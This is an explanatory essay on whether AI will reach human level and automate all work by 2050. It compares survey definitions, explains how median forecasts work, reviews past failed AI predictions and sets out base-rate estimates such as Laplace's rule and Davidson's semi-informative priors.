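# Will AI reach human level and automate all work by 2050? The evidence for and against

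## What forecasts mean by human-level AI and full automation

Human-level artificial intelligence is, roughly, AI that can do whatever people can do at least as well as they do it. Researchers, forecasters and economists have published many forecasts of when it will arrive, and fewer of when machines could take over every job. Nearly all of these writers have machine learning in mind. In machine learning, engineers run a procedure that adjusts a program's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs fit a large body of examples. They do not write out the rules the program follows.

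AI Impacts, a research project under Katja Grace, has the longest-running collection of such dates, having surveyed authors at leading AI venues since 2016. It sent out its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the combined answers give a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) by 2042. For the automation of every occupation, which AI Impacts calls "full automation of labour" (FAOL), the 50% date is 2098. The two dates are 56 years apart, even though the definitions of the two events are nearly the same.

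### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts has kept almost all of its questions the same from one survey to the next. Under the definition in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Portfolio's summary of the later question matches this wording. The tasks include plumbing and surgery as well as tax law, but respondents were to leave out any for which being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury. They were also to "think feasibility, not adoption". A machine that could drive any lorry better and more cheaply than a driver would count even if no haulage firm ever bought one. Finally, they were to assume that human science carries on without major disruption, so a researcher who expects a great war had to set that expectation aside.

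The FAOL question is about occupations instead. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* quotes the survey's wording, which counts an occupation as fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". FAOL arrives when "machines could be built" to do this for every occupation, even if nobody has lost a job.

An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, which is how the US Department of Labor's O\*NET database describes occupations. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can probably do every occupation too, since even deciding what to do next and fitting the pieces of a job together seems to be a task. Machines that can do every occupation might still fall short of HLMI, because HLMI also covers tasks that belong to no occupation. So if either milestone is harder, it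 is HLMI, and a forecaster with consistent beliefs should date FAOL at the same time or earlier. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) describes FAOL as "conceptually similar" to HLMI.

The answers came out in the opposite order, half a century apart. This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone contradicted themselves, because AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, at least in the 2023 survey. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts says it is unclear why the gap is so large, and that differences in definition and phrasing may account for part of it.

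*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, usefully separates three things a forecast might be about: what AI is technically capable of, whether organisations have put it to work, and whether society has changed as a result. But its summary also says that FAOL "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", which the survey wording does not support. If RAND's reviewers did not correct that reading, some of the researchers who answered the question may have read it the same way.

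### The several meanings of AGI

Most public forecasts use a different term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no settled definition. Sarma and colleagues mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The news outlet Cybernews used a looser definition when it polled 103 researchers in October 2026. It counted as AGI any system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Under that definition, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). That figure can't be directly compared with the 2042 date for HLMI, because the two groups were judging different events.

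The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and people with strong forecasting records, defines AGI much more exactly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives LEAP's definition as a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system is compared with how people performed in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise if professionals improve. It may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

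LEAP's definition is stricter than HLMI in one way and laxer in several others. A system that did excellent legal work at three times a lawyer's price would meet LEAP's cost criterion but not HLMI's. LEAP also excludes physical work and allows a system to fail a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, whereas HLMI allows no failures. On quality, however, LEAP specifies which humans the system is compared with, while AI Impacts leaves respondents to decide whether "human workers" means average workers or the best ones. LEAP's definition is itself slightly inconsistent, because a footnote to the same post describes the milestone as beating "top human performance" on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher bar for quality and a vaguer one for coverage.

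Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast events, has one question on "weakly general" AI and another on the first "general" AI system. Both depend on whether a system passes a fixed set of tests, which is easier to settle than a comparison with the workforce. But a system could pass every test and still be unable to do most jobs, or do a great many jobs while failing one test. The harder question includes a robotics threshold, so it covers some physical work but not all of it.

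The last milestone in common use is remote work automation, meaning AI that can do any job a person can do entirely through a computer. This definition excludes physical work and sets no limit on the AI's price, although a forecaster may add one.

| Milestone | Physical work? | Cost limit | Capability or use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Yes, every task | Cheaper than human workers | Capability |
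| FAOL | Yes, every occupation | Cheaper than human workers | Capability |
| AGI (LEAP) | No | Up to five times human labour | Capability, in a product on sale |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | No | None | Capability, on set tests |
| General AI (Metaculus) | In part, through robotics | None | Capability, on set tests |
| Remote work automation | No | None in the bare definition | Capability |

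The question of whether AI will automate all work by 2050 can be read in three ways. Will AI be able to do all cognitive tasks, meaning those that need no body? Will machines be able to do all tasks, including physical ones? Or will machines actually take over every occupation, so that employers no longer hire people for any of them? LEAP's AGI and remote work automation are attempts at the first question. HLMI and FAOL, read literally, both concern all tasks. None of the six in the table is a forecast that occupations will disappear, not even FAOL, despite its name.

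### A nurse under each definition

LEAP's definition of AGI counts only primarily non-physical occupations, so it would exclude ward nursing. A hospital nurse writes up notes, checks laboratory results and works out doses, but the definition covers these cognitive tasks only where they are also part of a desk job. Remote work automation excludes the ward nurse for a similar reason, but it covers a nurse who advises patients by telephone and video from home, even though the two may have the same training and title.

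A ward nurse puts in drips, turns heavy patients and gets a confused man back into bed without hurting him. Only the definitions of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) cover this work. Metaculus's definition of general AI requires some robotic skill, but a robot could show that skill in a test and still be unable to do a nurse's physical work.

The nurse also spends an hour sitting with a frightened patient. If the patient wants a person there because it is a person, the survey's exemption for intrinsically human advantages seems to apply, and HLMI could arrive without any machine being good at this task. Each respondent decides how much work the exemption covers. A respondent who thinks it covers a third of nursing has in mind an HLMI that leaves hospitals still needing many nurses, unlike one who thinks it covers little besides juries.

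Finally, none of the definitions in the table covers whether employers actually use the machines. Even if a machine that does all of the nurse's work better and more cheaply were available, a hospital might still employ the nurse because patients object, the law requires a qualified human, or the hospital has no money to rebuild its wards.

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI systems. Most benchmarks consist of questions and computer tasks, so a high score is evidence about cognitive work but provides little evidence about physical work. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to fit a model to its training examples, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It measures what developers put in, so a forecaster who extrapolates it also needs an argument about what abilities the additional compute will produce.

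Forecasts also depend on the quality of work they require. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI output on thousands of text-based tasks derived from O\*NET. They project that, if recent trends persist, language models will complete most such tasks by 2030 at "minimally sufficient quality", which means just good enough to accept. HLMI requires work that is better than a person's, so their projection is compatible with HLMI arriving much later.

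### How to read a median date

Forecasts usually reach the public as a single year, which is usually the median. A median of 2050 means the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to happen by 2050 as it is to happen later or never. 2050 need not be the most likely year. If the event had not happened by then, that alone would not show that the forecast was wrong, because it gave that outcome an even chance.

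The median also doesn't show how widely a forecast is spread over time. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of arrival by 2045 and 90% by 2055, while another gives 10% by 2028 and 90% by 2150. Both can have a median of 2050, but they hold very different views about the 2030s. The relevant number here is the probability of arrival by 2050, and the median shows only whether it is above or below 50%. With medians of 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL, the combined forecasts put HLMI above 50% by 2050 and FAOL below it, but how far above or below depends on the rest of each distribution.

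When a group makes forecasts, somebody also has to combine the answers. AI Impacts asked each researcher for three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them named the years by which they gave HLMI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance (the "fixed-probabilities framing"). The other half gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years (the "fixed-years framing"). AI Impacts then fitted a smooth curve, the cumulative form of a gamma distribution, to each person's three points and averaged the curves to produce the "aggregate forecast". Its 50% date is the year in which the average curve crosses 50%, which is not necessarily the year by which half of the researchers expect HLMI. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement. For instance, a gamma curve always approaches 100% eventually, so it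 cannot represent a researcher's view that HLMI may never come.

LEAP's published figures are medians in another sense: each is the middle answer when the experts' answers are put in order. If half of a panel said 2030 and the other half 2070, the conventional median would be 2050, a year that nobody had named. Such a split is plausible, since Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

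Some medians are conditional, and a date of that kind is earlier than the same forecaster's unconditional median would be. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's members for the probability that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and then for the year, supposing that this happens. The median expert gave 80%, and a median year of 2050. Because the second answer leaves aside every future in which AGI has not arrived by 2100, the chance of arrival by 2050 is not 50%. The rule is

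P(by 2050) = P(by 2050, given arrival before 2100) × P(arrival before 2100),

which comes to 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. The experts also put 75% on arrival by 2065, on the same condition, and that becomes 60%. The unconditional median, the year in which the chance passes 50%, therefore falls between the two, at about 2057 if the probability rises evenly. (This is approximate, since each input is the middle answer to a separate question.) With a smaller chance of arrival before 2100 the difference grows. Somebody who thought AGI only 30% likely this century could also report a conditional median of 2050, and would be giving it a 15% chance by that year.

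The forecast of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 also assumes that science continues undisturbed. For a reader who sees a 10% chance of a disruption that would rule out HLMI by then, the probability drops to 45%.

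## Past predictions of human-level AI and how they fared

Researchers have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and every date that has come due has passed without a machine that can do everything people do. Many people cite this record to dismiss the forecast of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, but some of the famous quotations from earlier forecasters are less striking in context, and one may be an invention.

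### What the founders of AI wrote

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They suggested that ten men spend two months of 1956 working on machines that would use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for people, and improve themselves. They conjectured that a machine could simulate any feature of intelligence if the feature was described precisely enough. For the summer, they promised "a significant advance" on "one or more of these problems", and they gave no date for human-level AI, although the proposal has a reputation for wild overconfidence.

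The proposers' judgement about hardware has probably held up less well. They accepted that existing computers might be too slow and small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, yet wrote that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity" but a lack of good programs. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) gives the memory of the IBM 701, a leading computer of the time, as 73,728 bits, or about nine kilobytes.

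Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958) began as a talk that Herbert Simon, a future Nobel laureate in economics, gave in November 1957. He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics found beautiful, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. The chess prediction is the easiest to check. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, as Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) recounts.

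Simon and Newell had admitted that working examples were "still very few". They could point to a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, another that proved theorems, and one that played a fair game of draughts. Some AI researchers of that generation also believed that finding the essence of great chess would mean finding the core of human intellect. A computer mastered chess in 1997, but human-level AI did not follow.

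Simon's most quoted forecast dates from 1960, when he wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, written for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI. In the same passage, Simon wrote that people would keep the jobs in which their comparative advantage was greatest. He expected these to include manual work in rough surroundings, operating earth-moving equipment, and face-to-face services.

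Simon's expectation that people would go on working does not seem to weaken his claim that machines would soon be able to do everything. He could consistently believe both, because comparative advantage depends on relative productivity. People can have it in some tasks even if machines are better at all of them, just as a lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him. Simon's forecast of capability failed in 1980, but he never forecast the end of human occupations, and his list of the work people would keep would fit in an article written today.

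The mathematician I. J. Good revised his predicted date over time. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until some time between about 1972 and 1989, if it came within a century at all. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year when machines could take over the hardest problems of science. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person around 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his 1962 date.

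Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth proposers, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is about thirty years, he was wrong by the late 1990s. In November 1970, Brad Darrach of *Life* magazine quoted him making a much worse forecast, that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being.

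Minsky denied the quotation and years later called it "made up". Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust Darrach, who got Alan Turing's first name wrong and imagined Shakey, a robot at Stanford, roaming the moon for months. According to the historian Daniel Crevier, Shakey could barely get down a straight corridor. A Stanford researcher who had dealt with Darrach said many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Still, none of this shows that Minsky was cautious in 1970. He later said he had shared John McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of him saying so is from 1981.

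### How widespread the optimism was

Most early publications on AI gave no date, and some people at least as eminent as Minsky expected much less. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had signed the Dartmouth proposal, but in 1961 he thought that efficient pattern recognition and translation might require a different type of computer. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a panel in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky pressed John Pierce of Bell Labs to be more hopeful. When Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually do, Pierce asked whether he would live to see them settled.

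The earliest survey that Muehlhauser knows of, from 1972, asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI when computers would reach adult human-level intelligence. Of these, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. By 2022, about 59% of the respondents had turned out to be wrong, but the largest group, who expected it to take more than 50 years, had not.

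Muehlhauser puts the peak of early AI hype between 1956 and 1973. He guesses that he might well have believed it himself after fewer than fifteen hours of study, spent mostly talking to optimists like Simon and Minsky. After more than forty hours, he thinks he would probably have agreed with the more skeptical Shannon and Pierce, though he admits to some doubt, and this is easy to think in hindsight. If a diligent outsider in 1965 could have seen what was wrong with the forecasts, their failure is a reason to examine the arguments for present forecasts closely, but not to add a standard number of years to every date, a correction Muehlhauser does not propose.

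### Funding cuts and the expert-systems boom

Governments lost patience well before Simon's twenty years were up. In 1966 an advisory committee found no immediate prospect of machine translation for general scientific text, and the US government cancelled its funding for translation projects. Britain's Science Research Council, facing a growing number of grant applications, commissioned an outsider's view from Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician. *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1972) was based on two months of reading and talking to researchers, and came out in 1973.

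Lighthill divided the field into advanced automation, computer models of the nervous system, and building robots, which he called a "bridge" between the other two. The work on automation and the nervous system had some respectable achievements, though fewer than people had hoped for, and the robots were even more disappointing. Lighthill wrote that no part of the field had made discoveries that produced "the major impact that was then promised". The British government later ended its support for AI research in all but two universities.

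Histories often describe the years that followed as the first "AI winter", though Nils Nilsson, who worked in the field at the time, remembered roughly 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes". By the early 1980s companies were buying expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions on one narrow kind of problem. The Digital Equipment Corporation used one to configure computer orders, and by 1986 the system was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The United States responded with a research consortium, and Britain restored the funding it had cut after the Lighthill report. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

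Muehlhauser thinks the excitement during the expert systems boom of the 1980s was mostly about selling useful, narrow products, not about forecasting human-level AI. A search for published forecasts of human-level AI by individuals found only three between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated computing power, with no apparent connection to expert systems. The phrase "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel at which senior researchers warned their own field against inflated expectations. People who say that AI researchers have repeatedly promised human-level machines are probably confusing the forecasts a few scientists made in the 1950s and 1960s with the industry's overselling of software in the 1980s.

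Funding is also a poor guide to which ideas will work. Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that simple neural networks had certain limits. Funding for research on them then dwindled to almost nothing, but today's leading AI systems are neural networks.

### Ninety-five dated forecasts and a spreadsheet error

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined whether forecasters err systematically, using a database of 257 predictions made since 1950. Two researchers had compiled the database from the literature for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Of the predictions, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, using the year to which the predictor had attached a 50% chance, or the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. He did not adjust dates predicted for slightly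 less capable AI or for superintelligent AI.

The predictions of human-level AI that Armstrong and Sotala examined were often fifty years apart. Of the 62 they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had added no value. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that could be checked against the predictor's life expectancy fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, which does not support the joke that people predict AI just in time to save themselves from dying.

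That conclusion about experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that Armstrong and Sotala's spreadsheet had no column for whether the predictor was an expert. It had eight columns for how the person had reached the prediction, including one labelled "expert authority". This seems to have meant either an expert's unexplained intuition or a layman's reliance on experts. Exactly 62 predictions carried the label. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread it. As a result, they had counted Good and at least four others as experts in some rows and as non-experts in others. They had also counted Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, as a non-expert and Brad Darrach of *Life* as an expert. The mistaken conclusion also appears in the 2014 paper by Armstrong and colleagues, published before the correction.

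Armstrong then compared the forecasts again, this time by the predictor's actual field. "AGI researchers" here are people who work specifically on general AI.

| Group | AI 10 to 25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The data are very sparse, as Armstrong says, but AGI researchers were twice as likely as AI researchers to predict a date 10 to 25 years away. After the correction, the forecasts still disagree widely and the cluster remains, though it is much weaker among AI researchers than Armstrong and Sotala had made it seem.

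The claim that experts do no better than others is now unsupported, but nobody has shown that they do better. The comparison covered only the dates people predicted, and since none had yet proved right, it could not have shown who was more accurate. Armstrong and Sotala had another reason for distrusting experts, which the error does not affect. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, but people who predict human-level AI get no such feedback.

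The sample also draws heavily on a few groups. Of 65 forecasts from this collection that Muehlhauser sorted, 46 came from three sources: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that one man conducted in 2011 and 2012. MIRI had ties to the futurists and had created the website that published most of the interviews. Compilers with ties to machine learning researchers might have found fairly different dates.

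AI Impacts' latest respondents, surveyed at the end of 2024, gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. That is about seventeen years ahead, inside the suspicious range. This is less damaging than it looks, because if human-level AI ever arrives, "twenty years from now" will have been the correct answer at some point. It would be more damaging if the predicted date stayed twenty years ahead as time passed, but a single survey can't show whether that is happening.

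### Sceptics who were wrong

Failed predictions that machines will never do something are harder to collect than failed predictions that they will do it by a certain date. A prediction of "never" has no deadline, so it can't be proved wrong until a machine does the thing.

The best-known denial came from the philosopher Dreyfus (1965), who argued in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that the programs of his day lacked some basic human ways of handling information, including the ability to tolerate ambiguity and to tell the essential from the accidental. He divided intelligent activity into four types and thought two could be programmed, but that significant progress on the other two would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", whose only existing prototype was the human brain.

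Armstrong and colleagues think Dreyfus was often right, and for the right reasons. He expected the optimism of 1965 to fade, thought decent chess computers were a long way off, and saw how much trouble ambiguous language would cause. Muehlhauser was also impressed, though he had not expected much from someone who wrote a dissertation on Heidegger.

But Dreyfus also wrote that "the boundary may be near" for what computers could do. Computers went on to reach grandmaster level at chess, as *IJCAI 1991 Panel* (Marsland and Wilkins, 1991) reported, and six years later Deep Blue, a digital computer, beat Kasparov. By 2014 digital computers could also translate most passages understandably and had beaten people at *Jeopardy!*, a quiz show full of ambiguous clues. Simon was right about the outcome in chess, but his prediction was thirty years too early. Dreyfus was right that success at chess would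 take a long time, but wrong to suggest that computers were close to their limit.

Dreyfus and his critics disagreed about how much he had said AI could not do. Papert's reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, has a section headed "Computers Can't Play Chess", followed by one headed "Nor Can Dreyfus". Dreyfus later said that he had never called AI's achievements impossible, though Armstrong and colleagues think that his 1965 text strongly suggests a limit. Muehlhauser notes that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed in the style of the time, with explicit symbols and rules. On this more charitable reading he was nearly right, because the systems that now handle ambiguous language, though they run on digital computers, are neural networks whose rules no programmer wrote out.

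In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that machines could not translate because translation requires intuition, which he said machines cannot have. He thought it required intuition because the words of one language do not match those of another one to one. He was right that the words do not match, but machines can now translate despite this.

### Whether old failures count against new forecasts

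Suppose that human-level AI arrives in 2040. Every forecast of an earlier date will then have failed. Now suppose that it arrives in 2200, or never. Every forecast of a date before 2026 will have failed in that case as well. In symbols,

P(all past dates failed, given arrival in 2040) = P(all past dates failed, given arrival in 2200) = 1.

We would expect the same record under either supposition, so the missed deadlines alone can't favour one over the other. Decades of effort without success do carry some information, which base-rate estimates try to quantify. In chess, for example, someone in 1990 could have cited Simon and Newell's failed prediction as a reason to doubt that a computer would soon beat the world champion, but one did so by 1997. How well the machines were already playing would have been a better guide.

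Past failures can reasonably reduce trust in forecasters, but trusting a forecast less is different from believing its opposite. Conversable Economist argues roughly that early overoptimism does not prove present optimism unfounded, but that the people with the most expertise may be so excited by progress that they understate the difficulties. Armstrong and Sotala recommend "dramatically increasing the uncertainty" in any timeline, which can raise or lower the probability of reaching a milestone by a given date. If the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) stays at 2042, a wider spread lowers the chance of HLMI by 2050 towards 50%. If the median for full automation of labor (FAOL) stays at 2098, a wider spread makes FAOL by 2050 more likely.

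The famous failed predictions are a weaker reason to trust AI forecasts less than their number suggests. People repeat Simon's prediction of twenty years and Minsky's disputed prediction of eight because they are striking, but hardly anyone repeats Shannon's remark that human-level AI would take a long time. The forecasters of the 1950s and 1960s also knew one another and reasoned from the same few programs, so their errors were not independent. It may be fairer to count them as one large mistake than as five or six.

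Today's forecasters have some advantages over earlier ones. Simon and Newell had a few programs that worked on small, tidy problems, whereas researchers can now ask experienced workers to grade AI output on thousands of tasks drawn from real jobs. Many forecasters now give probabilities, and some make forecasts they can check within a year or two, which gives them a little of the feedback that Good never had.

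In other ways their position has hardly changed. They still have to judge how hard the remaining tasks will be from the tasks that machines can do. The Dartmouth group's judgment was badly wrong but understandable. Computers were already doing calculations that had previously required highly skilled people, and Armstrong and colleagues point out that nobody then had reason to think that making sense of an English sentence would be much harder. Anyone raising money for AI also still faces the temptation to exaggerate. Patrick Winston, a leading AI researcher, said in the early 1980s that when funding was scarce the field had found itself "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration".

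Much of the disagreement about whether today's forecasts will fare better than past ones is about whether HLMI requires what Armstrong and colleagues call insight, or only what they call grind. Grind is hard work with methods that people already expect to succeed, and planners can often estimate fairly well how long it will take. Insight is an idea that nobody has had yet. Mathematicians seldom predict when the Riemann hypothesis, open since the nineteenth century, will be solved, because they know they can't schedule insights. If HLMI now needs only more computing power, data and engineering, today's forecasters are much better placed than Simon was in 1957. If it also needs a new insight, they are in much the same position as he was, and should be about as confident in a forecast of 2042 as he should have been in his forecast of 1967.

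## Estimates from base rates alone

Suppose someone knew only that researchers have worked on human-level AI since 1956 and have not yet built it. She would have to estimate its chance of arriving by 2050 from how long the effort has lasted and how such efforts usually turn out. That isn't much evidence, but it gives her a starting number without requiring her to judge how much work remains, which is the judgment Simon and Good got wrong.

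### Laplace's rule of succession

The simplest method comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. To apply this method to AI, we treat each year of research as a trial with the same chance p of success. We don't know p, so we start by assuming that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

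Now imagine a wheel that stops at random somewhere between 0 and 1. Spin it once to fix p, then once for each year, and count the year as a success if the wheel stops below p. For n years in a row to fail, the spin that fixed p must have been the lowest of all n + 1 spins. Each spin is equally likely to be the lowest, so

P(n failures) = 1/(n + 1), and P(n + m failures) = 1/(n + m + 1).

Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next m years fail too, given that the first n did:

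P(m more failures, given n failures) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

If each year since 1956 counts as one failed attempt, there have been 70 failures, and 24 years remain until 2050. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of success by then is 1 − 71/95, or about 25%.

This figure depends heavily on when the count starts. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, considers several starting dates. Starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable, leaves only 26 failures and raises the chance by 2050 to 47%. Starting in 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols, lowers it to 6%.

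If the count starts in 5000 BC, on the view that people have tried to automate their work since society began, the chance by 2050 is 0.3%. But this gives a year in the Bronze Age the same chance of producing AI as 2025. Davidson tried weighting the years by population, economic growth or technological progress. The period from 5000 BC to 1956 then counts as 139 to 220 modern years, and the chance by 2050 rises back to between 8% and 10%.

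The rule's more serious fault is its starting assumption that every value of p is equally likely. The average value is then a half, which implies that the Dartmouth group had a 50% chance of building human-level AI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Even Simon allowed twenty years. Anyone who knew how ambitious research projects usually go would have started with a much lower estimate, and would still be below 25% today.

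### Choosing a reference class

Davidson's remedy is to choose the chance of success in the first year, which he calls the "first-trial probability", by looking at comparable efforts. A prior is the probability someone holds before considering a given body of evidence, and he calls his "semi-informative" because it uses a little outside knowledge. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, then after n failures the chance of success within the next m trials is

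m/(N + n + m − 1).

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson's central choice is 300, which gives 24/393, or about 6% by 2050. (The formula also assumes a particular spread of belief about p, under which success within the first N − 1 trials is as likely as not.)

Failures matter less when the first-trial probability is lower. Someone who gave AI a 1/1000 chance per year in 1956 would now give it 1/1070. So seventy years without success can't by themselves justify a forecast close to zero. Davidson concludes that anyone who puts the chance by 2036 at about 1% must be relying mainly on the belief that the problem was extremely hard to begin with.

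He uses four reference classes, groups of past cases that might resemble AI. The table shows the first-trial probabilities he takes from them and the chance by 2050 that each implies, counting years from 1956.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance by 2050 | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious, feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | At least 1/3000; cautiously 1/300; optimistically 1/50 | At least 0.8%; 6%; 17% | Most informative |
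| High-impact technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or more strictly below 1/300 | Below 12%, or below 6% | Weakly informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 11% | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 9% | Least informative |

Davidson lists 11 scientific and technological advances for the reference class he finds most informative, and their median completion time is 75 years. The list is biased because all 11 succeeded, so his cautious estimate gives AI only a 25% chance of succeeding in its first century. The figure for mathematics uses the best data, an AI Impacts study of how long conjectures stay open, but it is hard to see why building a general intelligence would be much like proving a theorem.

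Davidson calls all four arguments "fairly weak". He favours a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 and accepts that a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more. His reviewers suggested other reference classes. A reader of his Effective Altruism Forum summary, *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, observed that the same prior should then apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and a cure for ageing. This is a useful check, and Davidson's second class is a version of it. He supposes that scientists are working on ten transformative technologies and expects fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in a decade. Somebody who finds 6% absurd for mind reading needs a reason to treat AI differently. The obvious reasons are technical, and a base rate doesn't account for them.

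### Counting researchers or computing power

Many more people work on AI now than in 1960, so a year of research today might deserve more weight. Davidson therefore also tries treating each 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far as one trial. He assumes that a research field normally grows 4.3% a year, based on American research as a whole, and that AI grows about 11% a year, based on the growth in published papers. Each year of AI research then counts as roughly two and a half ordinary years, and with his central first-trial probability the chance by 2050 rises from 6% to 11%. The chance rises by a smaller factor than two and a half because the past years of failure also count for more.

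He also tries counting each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest training run as a trial. Computing power has grown so fast that the years to 2036 could contain many trials. In his aggressive scenario, in which the largest run costs $100 billion by 2036, the 16 years to that date contain more than a third as many trials as the 64 years before them. His central estimates for AGI by 2036 are 4% counting years, 8% counting researchers and 15% counting computing power. The last estimate puts half its weight on models that start the count late.

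At the end of 2020, Davidson combined the three methods, assigned a 10% probability to AGI being impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100, with a range from 5% to 35%. His central estimate for 2050 therefore lies between 8% and 20%. He also calculated that if 2025 passed without AGI, as it now has, his central estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6%. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost, so these estimates don't cover physical work.

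Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) describes the underlying model as a sequence of Bernoulli trials, which are repeated attempts with two possible outcomes, like tosses of a biased coin. One reader on the forum LessWrong called this "useless" because AI research has no clear-cut first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson admits that the trials are unrealistic, but says they are only a way to generate a curve over total effort, and that his results depend on the inputs, not the coin-tossing. That seems right to me about the shape of the curve, but somebody still has to guess the first-trial probability, which is the most important input.

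Another reader, commenting on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, would count the people interested in the question instead of years. If their number grows exponentially, most of them live near the end of the effort, so AGI is probably close. But interest was also growing fast in 1965, and the same reasoning would have misled anyone who used it then.

### Multiplying a chain of conditions

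AGI may require several separate achievements, such as good vision, planning and social skill. Davidson found that this need not make AGI less likely. When he split AGI into two independent parts and held the chance of success in the first century fixed, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4%. The split makes early success less likely and moves that probability to later years. He assumed only that at least one part was unfinished in 2020. To get a much lower estimate, a forecaster has to claim that several parts remain and that each is hard.

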